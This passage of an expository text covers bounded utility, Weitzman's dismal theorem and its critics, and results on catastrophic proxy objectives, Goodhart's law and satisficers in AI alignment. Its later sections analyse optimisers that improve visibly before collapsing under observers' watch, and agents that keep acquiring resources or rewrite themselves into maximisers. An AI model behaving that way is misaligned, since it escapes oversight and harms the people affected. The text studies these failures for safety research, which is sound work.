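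Consumption can't go below zero, but utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, as it does with the logarithm. This matters a great deal in the study of catastrophes, but makes no difference in everyday applications, where nobody's consumption gets near zero.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. His answer, which he calls the dismal theorem, is that the amount can be unlimited.

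1. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption after climate damage. Future marginal utility is then e^(−γY). If people give future utility the same weight as their own, the expected value of e^(−γY) is how much present consumption an extra future unit is worth.
2. Suppose Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s. The expected value is e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2), which is finite. With γ = 2 and μ = 1, it is 0.22 when s is 0.5, 1 when s is 1, 403 when s is 2, and 8.9 million when s is 3.
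3. Nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from n observations, such as the results of n scientific studies. Weitzman starts with a prior probability density for s that is proportional to s^(−k). After n observations, the density at large values of s still falls only as fast as s^(−(n+k)).
4. To allow for the uncertainty, we average the figures in step 2 over all possible values of s, weighted by their probability. The figures grow faster than any power of s, while the weights shrink only as a power of s. So the average is infinite, no matter how many observations there are.

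When γ is above 1, the same calculation gives an expected utility of minus infinity. Not knowing s turns a thin-tailed normal distribution into a fat-tailed one, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely. Weitzman's general version doesn't need the normal distribution. It holds even if consumption has a positive minimum for each value of s, because s might be larger.

More observations do not remove the infinity, but they move its source to lower levels of consumption. With γ = 2, k = 1, an observed standard deviation of 0.5 and 4 observations, the probability density of Y times the marginal utility at Y rises without limit as consumption falls below about a seventh of its median. With 49 observations, this rise doesn't begin until consumption is about one 44-billionth of the median, which for most people would be far less than a cent a year. An infinite expectation that depends on such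 low consumption is due more to the formula than to the climate.

Weitzman thinks climate change is a case with few observations. From 22 studies, he roughly estimated a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these figures unbelievably crude, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

### Weitzman's own floor

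Weitzman gets finite answers by adding a floor. He assumes that people die if consumption falls to a level D, gives death a utility of 0, and works out D from the value people place on their lives. Let λ be the extra consumption they demand, per unit of risk, for accepting a small risk of death, in multiples of present consumption. With γ = 2, D is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption, and the utility of death is λ lower than the utility of present consumption.

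For one person, Weitzman takes λ to be roughly 100, so D is about 1% of present consumption. For the end of civilisation, or of life on Earth, he thinks λ should be much higher, but he can't say how high. He proves that the value of an extra unit of future consumption rises without limit as λ does. His theorem therefore concerns a series of models with lower and lower floors, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's concerns a series of worlds with lower and lower minima.

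He calculates that with λ = 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same calculation gives very different answers for other floors:

| λ | Lowest level of consumption, D | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

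Weitzman says that bounding utility or cutting off the tail of the distribution removes the infinity, but that the answer then depends on a bound nobody knows how to choose. The table supports this. A floor guarantees a finite answer, but people who agree that there is a floor can still disagree about whether to give up a twentieth of their consumption or nearly all of it.

### Replies from other economists

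Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to assigning zero consumption a utility of minus infinity. Suppose there is a very small chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With that utility function, society should pay even when the probability is 10^(−1,000,000). But real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, which in effect puts a floor under utility.

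The asteroid example uses an infinite penalty, which conflicts with the continuity axiom even when there are only finitely many outcomes. Assuming that consumption never reaches exactly zero would avoid this conflict, but the objection would still hold because, with −1/c, the same reasoning applies to a small enough positive level of consumption.

Nordhaus also shows that fat tails aren't enough to make expected utility infinite. If the probability density of consumption is proportional to c^a near zero, expected utility is finite exactly when a + 2 − γ > 0. For example, it is finite if γ = 2.5 and a = 1.5, but infinite if γ = 3.5 and a = 1. With γ = 2, it is finite for every positive a. Weitzman gets an infinite result because his fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which makes extremely low levels of consumption far more likely.

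Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing people do can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are the same under every policy and can't affect the choice between them. He also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough to produce the dismal result. This is only partly reassuring, because Weitzman's argument is about events outside past experience, and the historical record contains few of those.

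*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2011) replies that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility has a limit, its expected value is finite for any distribution, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, suppose one risk has a 2% chance of halving consumption and a 0.1% chance of cutting it to 1% of its current level, while another has only a 5% chance of halving it. With γ = 2, the first risk's disasters contribute 10.08 to expected marginal utility and the second's contribute 0.2. If marginal utility can't exceed 10, they contribute 0.09 and 0.2, so the second risk is more serious.

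A limit on marginal utility is a stronger requirement than a floor. If utility can fall by at most 10 units for each unit of consumption lost, then losing everything lowers utility by a finite amount. The converse is false, since the function 2√c has a floor at 0 but unlimited marginal utility near zero. The dismal theorem applies to this function. People with it would pay an enormous price per unit for the first small amount of guaranteed future consumption, even though the most utility they could lose is finite.

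Kenneth Arrow had argued for bounded utility since 1951 and returned to the subject late in life. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) proposes several convenient utility functions that are bounded above and below, so that economists can keep fat-tailed distributions without getting infinite expected utilities. In such functions, relative risk aversion typically rises with consumption. It can't be a constant γ, because every value of γ leaves utility unbounded on at least one side.

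Replacing −1/c with −1/(c + 0.01) in the standard formula gives utility a floor of −100 but barely changes it near present consumption. Relative risk aversion at present consumption is 1.98 instead of 2, and utility when consumption halves is −1.96 instead of −2. Economists could not tell the two functions apart using survey or market data about ordinary risks, so the standard formula's success in economics is no evidence that utility lacks a floor. Ikefuji and co-authors similarly point out that a catastrophe model that works well in the centre may not work at the edges.

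Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas of his approach than to its technical details. His own calculations with a floor show that extreme risks can dominate a decision, as he warned, even when the expectation is finite.

This debate is about how bad things can get for a given group of people. If there can be any number of people, a floor on each person's utility doesn't put a floor on the total. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) assumes that each person's utility has a ceiling and a floor and that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, so expected total utility is finite. But the total can still be arbitrarily low if enough people have bad lives, so it still lacks a floor in the sense that matters to Parfit.

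### A St Petersburg game with losses

The proof that continuity requires a floor used a gamble H with ever worse and ever less likely disasters. Such a gamble is easy to construct with the standard utility function. Someone whose utility from consumption c is −1/c starts with c = 1 and tosses a coin until it lands heads. Their consumption falls to 1/2 if that happens on the first toss, 1/4 if on the second, 1/8 if on the third, and so on. These outcomes have utilities −2, −4, −8, … and probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so expected utility is −1 − 1 − 1 − … = −∞.

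The player has a 75% chance of keeping at least a quarter of their consumption. Yet they would rather have it cut to a trillionth for certain than play, or even than accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of having to play. In the ordinary St Petersburg game, where consumption doubles with each toss instead, their expected utility is finite, at −1/3, and they value the game at exactly 3 units of consumption.

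Death arguably puts a floor under losses of income, as in Weitzman's model, because nobody can live on a trillionth of their income. The number of victims has no such limit. Suppose the game leads to a year of torture for 2^n people if the first heads comes on toss n, and each victim lowers utility by 1. The game has a 99.9% chance of producing at most 1,024 victims, but a person with this utility function would still choose the certain torture of a trillion people over playing it. That choice should disturb anyone who believes that suffering always counts in full.

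The dominance problems also recur, as in a version of Russell and Isaacs's story of Lin's tickets with the signs reversed. Given two such games with separate coins, this person would rather accept any result of the second, plus a hundred extra victims, than play the first, even though the games are identical.

An agent with a utility ceiling but no floor is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. The ceiling limits how much value a mugger can promise to create, but not how much harm the mugger can offer to end. If "pay me and I will create a vast number of happy people" fails, the mugger can try "pay me and I will release a vast number of people I am torturing". In de Blanc's model, such an agent can even be unable to compare policies by expected utility.

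### Arguments for a ceiling alone

Continuity, dominance and Savage's seventh axiom treat good and bad outcomes alike, so they support both an upper and a lower bound on utility, or neither. Aumann's argument concerns only prizes, but it rests on an intuition about one kind of gamble and does not address whether utility is bounded below.

The best argument for treating the two ends differently comes from aversion to risk. Suppose value can be any number, positive or negative, and a person never prefers a gamble to getting its average value for certain. Their utility function then gets no steeper as value rises. Such a function can level off at the top, but it can't level off at the bottom. If it falls by 1 unit between 0 and −1, it must fall by at least 1 more with every further step down, so it has no floor. A person therefore can't combine all three of the following:

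- Value has no lowest possible level.
- They are never willing to gamble for the sake of risk itself, even among catastrophes.
- Continuity and dominance apply to infinite gambles such as H.

A ceiling on utility fits easily with caution, but a floor would force someone to gamble with billions of lives in some situations, as in the example of the government choosing between disasters. This is a reason to accept continuity for enormous prizes and reject it for enormous penalties.

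Requiring independence from distant events also rules out a lower bound for any utility function of total value that is bounded above. The only such functions that give this independence are −e^(−x) and its rescalings, which are unbounded below.

Both arguments assume that total value can fall without limit. If the universe can hold only so much suffering, a cautious person's utility can have a lower bound. For instance, if x is the distance from the worst possible state, the utility function 1 − e^(−x) is concave everywhere, as caution requires, and lies between 0 and 1. Nobody knows whether such a limit exists, and if it does, it may be too low to matter in practice.

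Neither argument reduces the drawback of dropping the lower bound. Someone who drops it avoids gambling between catastrophes, but accepts a trillion certain victims over a game that would probably harm four people or fewer. A very low bound still seems better, and it satisfies continuity, but someone who cares more about caution in every catastrophe than about infinite gambles can reasonably disagree.

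Utility can also be bounded below but not above, as with 2√c or any other standard function with γ below 1. This might suit someone who thinks that nothing is worse than extinction and that the future could be good without limit. Such a person ignores sufficiently unlikely threats, but would accept near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of a good enough future. If a machine has an incomplete objective, the lower bound limits how much they can lose relative to the status quo, since the machine can do nothing worse to them than extinction. Their loss relative to the best feasible future has no such limit, because the better that future is, the more they lose when the machine brings about a different one.

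## How near the floor a slightly wrong objective can lead

A floor on utility limits the damage a wrong objective can do, but that is little comfort if an almost correct objective can still lead all the way down to the floor. Cross and colleagues study when this can happen with bounded utility functions, including cases where the proxy covers every attribute.

In the model, researchers want an agent to optimise the world for true utility, f. Training gives the agent its own function, g. The researchers can't ensure that g equals f, only that it passes some test of similarity, which the paper calls a proxy condition. Any function that passes is a proxy. The researchers then let the agent act on the world.

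An optimiser is a rule that takes g, a starting probability distribution over states and an optimising power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is as close as we like to its highest value. The paper also requires expected g to approach that value, which follows if g is bounded. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

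A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, expected true utility ends at or below η as k goes to infinity. It is catastrophic, without qualification, if η is the lowest true utility in the world. The loss against the optimum is then at least the highest true utility minus η. (The paper calls this difference the maximum regret, but it is the minimum.)

"Lowest" here means lowest among the states of the world in question. If they all have a true utility between 0.6 and 0.7, even a catastrophic proxy can reduce true utility by at most 0.1.

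### A railway junction

The simplest version has finitely many states. The functions f and g take values between 0 and 1, and g passes the test if it differs from f in at most a fraction β of the states.

In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. A train slows down if it turns, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | True utility | Proxy |
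|---|---|---|
| both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both trains turn | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is wrong about one setting in four, so it passes if β is 1/4. The crash has the highest proxy value, so every optimiser ends there. The route depends on the starting distribution. With a Boltzmann optimiser, expected true utility changes as follows:

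| Optimising power k | All settings equally likely at first | Crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.01 |

Anyone watching the second railway would see the service improve before it collapsed. Cross and colleagues worry about this kind of failure, in which the runaway comes without warning even though people are watching for signs of misalignment.

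Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. Suppose the world has N states, true utility isn't the same in all of them, and no state has a true utility of 1. A catastrophic proxy then passes the test exactly when β is at least 1/N. One such proxy matches f except that it raises a worst state to 1. Every other state is below 1, so every optimiser ends in that state. If β is less than 1/N, the test allows no errors, so only f passes. Ten switches have 1,024 settings and thirty have over a billion, so a test this strict soon becomes impossible to carry out as the number of switches grows.

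Perfect states relax the requirement. Suppose people rate the setting where both trains go straight at 1 instead of 0.9. The crash now ties with that setting on the proxy, so some optimisers will choose the perfect setting. A catastrophic proxy must therefore make a second error and mark that setting down too. In general, if M of the N states are perfect and true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy passes exactly when β is at least (M + 1)/N (Theorem 4.2). The proxy has to mark down every perfect state, or an optimiser could end in one. It also has to change the value of at least one other state, because otherwise a middling state would still outrank the worst one. In a world of 1,000 states with 99 perfect ones, any β below 10% rules out catastrophic proxies.

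A proxy can still be very dangerous without being catastrophic for every optimiser. If the proxy scores the perfect setting and the crash equally, a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities ends with an even chance of each. This proxy still passes when β is 1/4.

### A spike at the worst state

In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to exclude every catastrophic proxy. A state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The functions f and g are continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. The researchers choose a tolerance α and a probability density for sampling states, and they accept g if the chance that it differs from f by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that for every f, however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes.

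They construct one as follows:

1. Trim the extremes of f, so that it lies between λ and 1 − λ, with λ no larger than α/2. No value changes by more than α/2, and no state has a value of 1 any more.
2. Pick a state b where true utility is 0, and add a spike there that rises to 1. Add another spike elsewhere that falls to 0, since the proxy must reach 0 somewhere.
3. Make both spikes so thin that the chance of sampling a state in either is below β.

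The tip of the upward spike is the only state where g equals 1, so every optimiser concentrates probability around b. Because f is continuous, it is close to 0 near b, so expected true utility falls to 0.

Let the world be a line from 0 to 1, with true utility equal to x, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The proxy is f trimmed to between 0.05 and 0.95, with an upward spike at x = 0 and a downward one at x = 0.5, each extending 0.003 from its tip. The spikes cover 0.9% of the line, so the proxy passes under uniform sampling. A check of 100 random states has a 74% chance of missing the upward spike. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from a uniform distribution first raises expected true utility from 0.5 to about 0.90, at k = 100. Expected true utility then falls to 0.13 by k = 200 and 0.002 by k = 300.

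Even if only one state had a true utility of 0, and the researchers knew which one and tested it, a spike right beside it would still bring true utility as close to 0 as we like.

Cross and colleagues admit that their construction isn't particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Requiring both functions to be smooth isn't enough on its own to make random testing reliable at finding spikes when the world has many dimensions. Suppose neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. On a line, a spike of nearly full height then covers about a tenth of the world, and sampling would soon find it. But if each state is a list of 100 numbers, the spike fits inside a cube with sides of 0.2, which fills about one part in 10^70 of the world.

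### Every attribute, but the wrong trade-offs

The paper's third model is based on Neth's suggestion that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be too simple. True utility and the proxy are both continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Cross and colleagues call this kind of proxy a tradeoff proxy, because it can differ from true utility only in how it trades attributes off. For example, true utility might be 2a + b and the proxy a + 2b.

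How low a slightly wrong objective can push true utility depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then by Theorem 6.1 an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. The worst case is therefore the point on the frontier with the lowest true utility.

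The paper's example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. The paper gives no figures, so suppose we measure meals m and satisfaction c on scales from 0 to 10, the budget requires m² + c² ≤ 100, and true utility is m + c. The best state has about 7.1 of each, for a true utility of 14.1. The lowest points on the frontier are its two ends, where one attribute is 10 and the other is 0.

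For each end, there is a tradeoff proxy that leads the agent to it. One such proxy is c − 5√(10 − m), for m up to 10, which rises with both meals and satisfaction. Starting from 10 meals and no satisfaction, the restaurant could gain 1 unit of satisfaction by giving up only 0.05 units of meals. But the proxy penalises the first lost meals so steeply that this trade lowers it from 0 to −0.12. Its highest feasible value is at m = 10 and c = 0, so the agent serves as many meals as possible and nobody likes them.

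One half of the theorem's proof shows that a tradeoff proxy can't have its maximum off the frontier. If it did, some other feasible state would have more of one attribute and no less of the rest, and so a higher proxy value. The other half constructs a proxy for any given frontier point. The states with at least as much of every attribute as that point form a corner-shaped region, whose only feasible state is the point itself. Cross and colleagues wrap a surface closely around this region so that it touches the feasible set only at that point. Shifted copies of the surface are the proxy's levels, so all states on one copy have the same proxy value.

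In the restaurant example, true utility ends at 10 in the worst case, well above the 0 it would reach if the agent wasted the whole budget. A proxy can lead to the lowest value only if the feasible set contains a state from which every move to another state raises one attribute and lowers another. The paper describes such sets as possible but not very natural, and illustrates them with a rhombus. Another example is a fixed sum that must be spent in full on two things, a and b. If true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, the agent spends everything on b, which is the worst possible split. At the other extreme, if one state has the most of every attribute, all tradeoff proxies lead to it.

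Maximizing a slightly wrong proxy can still bring true utility very close to its lowest value without reaching it. In the earlier example, s1 + s2 ≤ 0 and true utility is −1 + 1/(1 + e^(−s1) + e^(−s2)), so a large enough loss of either attribute is nearly as bad as anything can be. Suppose that neither attribute can fall below −10 and that the proxy is s1 + 0.99 × s2. True utility gives the attributes equal weight near the best state, where both are 0. Each unit of s2 that the machine swaps for a unit of s1 raises the proxy by 0.01, so it keeps swapping until s1 is 10 and s2 is −10. True utility falls from −0.667 to −0.99995, compared with −0.99998 in the worst feasible state. The proxy's weights were within 1% of the correct ones near the best state, but the proxy lacks the diminishing returns that would have made the machine stop.

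The machine would have ended in the same state if the proxy had left out s2. Theorem 6.1 doesn't cover that case, because a function that ignores an attribute isn't strictly increasing in it. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine with an incomplete proxy uses up all its resources, so if its path converges, it ends on the Pareto frontier. When the feasible set is bounded, Theorem 6.1 implies that some complete proxy leads to the same state. Including every attribute therefore makes the worst case avoidable but no better, since a misweighted attribute may end up anywhere on the frontier, while an omitted one always goes to its minimum.

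### Agreement everywhere

The spike gets through because the researchers require agreement in most states and not in all of them. If the proxy is within ε of true utility in every state, the loss is small. Let x* be a state that maximises f, and let y be a state that maximises g. Then:

- f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at y.
- g(y) ≥ g(x*), because y maximises g.
- g(x*) ≥ f(x*) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at x*.

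So f(y) ≥ f(x*) − 2ε, and the loss against the optimum is at most 2ε. We can't replace 2ε with anything smaller. If two states have true utilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the proxy can rate both at 0.55, and the machine may choose the worse one, for a loss of 0.1, which equals 2ε.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more detailed bound, in which the loss is at most f(x*) minus the highest proxy value, plus the largest overestimate. Underestimates do little harm unless the proxy badly underrates every good option, but a large overestimate of any single option can cause a large loss. At the railway junction the bound is 0.9 − 1 + 1 = 0.9, which is exactly the loss from the crash.

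The guarantee extends to agents that act repeatedly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. If its utility function is never wrong by more than ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 out of a possible 100, and the bound doesn't grow over time even if the agent can rewrite itself. But this bound holds only if the agent maximises its utility function perfectly. If its choices can fall short of the best by 0.01 in discounted utility, and it can rewrite itself, the guarantee weakens exponentially and is worthless after about 900 steps.

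An omitted attribute can make ε too large for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose true utility and the proxy both lie between 0 and 1, and two states differ only in an attribute the proxy omits. One state has a true utility near 1 and the other near 0. The proxy gives both the same value, so it must be wrong by about 1/2 or more in at least one of them. The guarantee then allows a loss of about 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole range.

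The error is usually worse than that, because designers fit a proxy to familiar states. Suppose true utility is the sigmoid of happiness plus beauty, and beauty is normally about 3.32. A designer who leaves beauty out might use the sigmoid of happiness plus 3.32, which is accurate while beauty stays near that level. If beauty falls to −100 while happiness stays at 3.32, the proxy is still 0.9987 but true utility is practically 0, so ε is almost as large as the whole utility range. A test on everyday states would find no error, and the machine would head for the states where the error is largest. A floor on utility keeps ε finite, but only a limit on how far beauty can fall, or a proxy that includes beauty, can make ε small.

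### How likely are catastrophic proxies?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist but acknowledge that they haven't shown that training is likely to produce one. Showing this would require a probability distribution over the functions that training can produce. A natural choice would make simpler functions more probable, since there is some evidence that trained models favour them, but simplicity depends on the programming language in which we measure a function's length. We could design a language in which nearly every short program outputs a given catastrophic function, or one in which hardly any does, so the probability can be almost anything. A useful estimate would need facts about how real training works.

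Buckman and colleagues give a reason to expect harmful overestimates even when nobody constructs a spike. They study agents that use a fixed set of data to choose a policy, which is a rule for acting. In most real tasks, they argue, there are vastly more bad policies than good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. Some bad policies will then look excellent by chance, and an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one of these. Researchers have often observed such overestimation in deep reinforcement learning, usually together with poor performance. These errors come from ignorance about the environment, not about human values, but a learned proxy for those values could go wrong in the same way wherever its training data are thin.

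Marklund and colleagues average performance over possible true utility functions, all bounded between −1 and 1. A robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the whole world. The researchers call average performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold somewhere between these two cases. This threshold can be well above the worst possible outcome.

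To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum number of bits of information about true utility. This minimum is the product of a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and a factor of 1/p, where p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The 1/p factor appears because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to cover a great many outcomes, not just one safe one.

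For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the average performance of random objectives plus half a standard deviation is 0.001. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. That is a lot, but companies train language models on far more text. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Whether designers could specify a safe objective therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

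Their theorem also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is terrible reveals nothing about how bad another would be. A second version gives each group of similar outcomes a single true utility, but the groups' utilities are still independent. The authors acknowledge this limitation and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. It matters because training a model on human judgements works only to the extent that judgements about some outcomes carry over to others.

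They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designers can supply, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than acting without any information. They limit optimisation by applying a Boltzmann optimiser to policies and keeping k low. On the railway where a crash is unlikely at first, the best value of k is about 17, which gives an expected true utility of 0.88. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy's expected value keeps rising long after true utility has started to fall.

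## Bounding the AI system's objective instead

Whether human utility is bounded depends on what people care about. A separate proposal is to give an AI system a bounded objective, whatever human utility is like. This limits the proxy rather than true utility, and either can be bounded without the other. Designers can at least carry out this proposal, because they choose the proxy's formula, even though they can't choose people's values.

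Some bounds on the objective don't change what the machine does. In the example where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, a machine that maximises happiness x when beauty y can fall to −100 ends with a true utility of about −96. If the designers replace x with the sigmoid of x, which never exceeds 1, the machine ends in the same state, because the sigmoid is highest where x is highest. Moving there from the state with the highest true utility raises the bounded proxy by only about 0.02, but the objective doesn't penalise the loss of beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that unmentioned attributes end at their minimum covers every continuous, strictly increasing proxy, including bounded ones.

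### A proxy that stops rising

The theorem doesn't cover a proxy that levels off completely at a point the machine can reach. A cap of 5, as in min(x, 5), would have no effect in this world, because happiness can't get that high. But with min(x, 3), every state with a happiness of at least 3 has the same proxy value. These states include the best feasible one, with a true utility of 6.64, and also one with a happiness of 3 and a beauty of −100. The outcome depends on how the machine chooses among them. If the world starts with 2 of each attribute, three simple rules give very different results:

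| Among tied states, the machine picks the one with | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smallest change from the starting state | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| the highest happiness | 4.32 | −100 | −96 |
| the lowest use of resources | 3 | −100 | −97 |

The seemingly cautious rule of saving resources leads to the worst of the tied states, because lowering beauty frees resources. The cap also has to be low enough. With a cap of 4.3, every tied state has a beauty below about −1.7, so true utility can't exceed about 2.6. To choose a good cap, designers need to know how much happiness people can have before it lowers beauty too much, which is information the proxy leaves out.

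A further problem arises if the machine can't be sure it has reached the cap. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping, so it may keep acquiring resources to check.

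The same thing happens in the happiness and beauty world. Suppose actual happiness differs from the level the machine aims for by a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The machine maximises the expected value of min(x, 3). A higher target always makes happiness slightly less likely to fall short of 3, so the expected value is strictly increasing in the target, and the machine again drives beauty to its minimum. Lowering beauty from 0 to −100 raises the expected value of the proxy by less than 0.0004, while true utility falls by about 100.

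The machine would stop sooner if its objective included a penalty for the resources it uses or the changes it makes. But the penalty, not the cap, would then protect beauty, and it would have to cover the right things to do so.

### Capping the expected value

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this from maximising a bounded utility function. In its example, a satisficer aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. It stops once it is 90% sure it has built ten, without making more or recounting them.

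A commenter on the post wrote the two designs as formulas. If x is the number of paperclips and E is the expected value, the satisficer ranks options by min(E[x], 9) and the bounded maximiser by E[min(x, 9)]. Suppose each can have nine paperclips for certain or a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. The long shot has an expected value of ten paperclips, so the satisficer is equally willing to take it. The bounded maximiser rejects it, because it values even 10^101 paperclips at only 9. The bounded maximiser therefore avoids such absurd gambles, but it can still check endlessly, which the satisficer's cap on expected value prevents.

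The post's main argument is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximiser. A maximiser's decisions produce at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, so becoming one can be an easy way to reach the target. In another commenter's example, Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show where a coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or reaches a second round, in which she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9 and meets her target.

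Sally could avoid rewriting herself by committing to a whole plan in advance, but she would then behave like a maximiser in this game. The example doesn't show that satisficers usually become maximisers, since a satisficer that can already reach its target doesn't need to change. But it may still choose to, because a plan that includes becoming or building a maximiser also meets the target. As another commenter complained, a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies what it does when several options are good enough.

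### Small chances of very large values

Under uncertainty, even a strictly increasing bound can change what a machine does. Cross and colleagues prove that, for a bounded proxy, an optimiser makes high proxy values almost certain exactly when it brings the proxy's expected value close to the maximum. These are their two requirements of a powerful optimiser, and they are equivalent here because very unlikely outcomes have little effect on a bounded proxy's expected value. If the proxy lies between 0 and 1, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in some other state can change its expected value by at most 0.001.

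If the proxy has no upper bound, its expected value can rise even as the agent becomes less likely to reach a high-value state. Suppose an agent with power k has a 1/k chance of reaching a state worth k², and otherwise reaches a state worth 0. The expected value is k, which grows without limit, but at k = 1,000,000 the agent has a 99.9999% chance of reaching the state worth 0. If the proxy has no lower bound, the expected value can fall without limit even when the agent is almost certain to reach an excellent state, because the remaining outcomes can get worse faster than their probability shrinks.

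A bounded objective therefore stops a machine from pursuing ever smaller chances of ever larger values, just as bounded utility lets a person refuse Pascal's mugger. The machine then reaches states where the proxy is high more reliably, which is good for people only if those states are good. A machine that maximises expected happiness and wastes its resources on a hopeless gamble might do less damage than one that reliably sacrifices all the beauty for happiness.

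### When large scores are mostly error

Very high proxy values are also suspicious because they may result from a mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, whose title refers to the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their simple model, each option has a true value G and a measured value M = G + ξ, where ξ is an error, and optimisation means keeping only the options with the highest M.

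What happens depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and ξ is independent of it. The error is at least 0.01, and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.01/x)³. Most errors are tiny, but a calculation shows what stricter selection does:

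| Lowest M accepted | Share of options that pass | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.74 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 200 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850 million | 0.53 |

Since G can't exceed 1, a score of 10 must be almost entirely error, so it provides almost no information about G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this kind of reversal occurs generally with power-law errors with finite variance. With exponential errors, the average of G levels off instead of falling.

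A cap works well here if it is set at the right level. A machine that maximises min(M, 1.01) and breaks ties at random gets an average G of 0.99, but with a cap of 10 it gets 0.53. Replacing M with M/(1 + M), which is bounded but strictly increasing, doesn't help because the ranking of options stays the same.

In this example, too much optimisation loses the gains but never does worse than picking at random. The result can be much worse if the size of the errors depends on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which G is at most 0 but has no lower bound, and the error has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of G falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of G.

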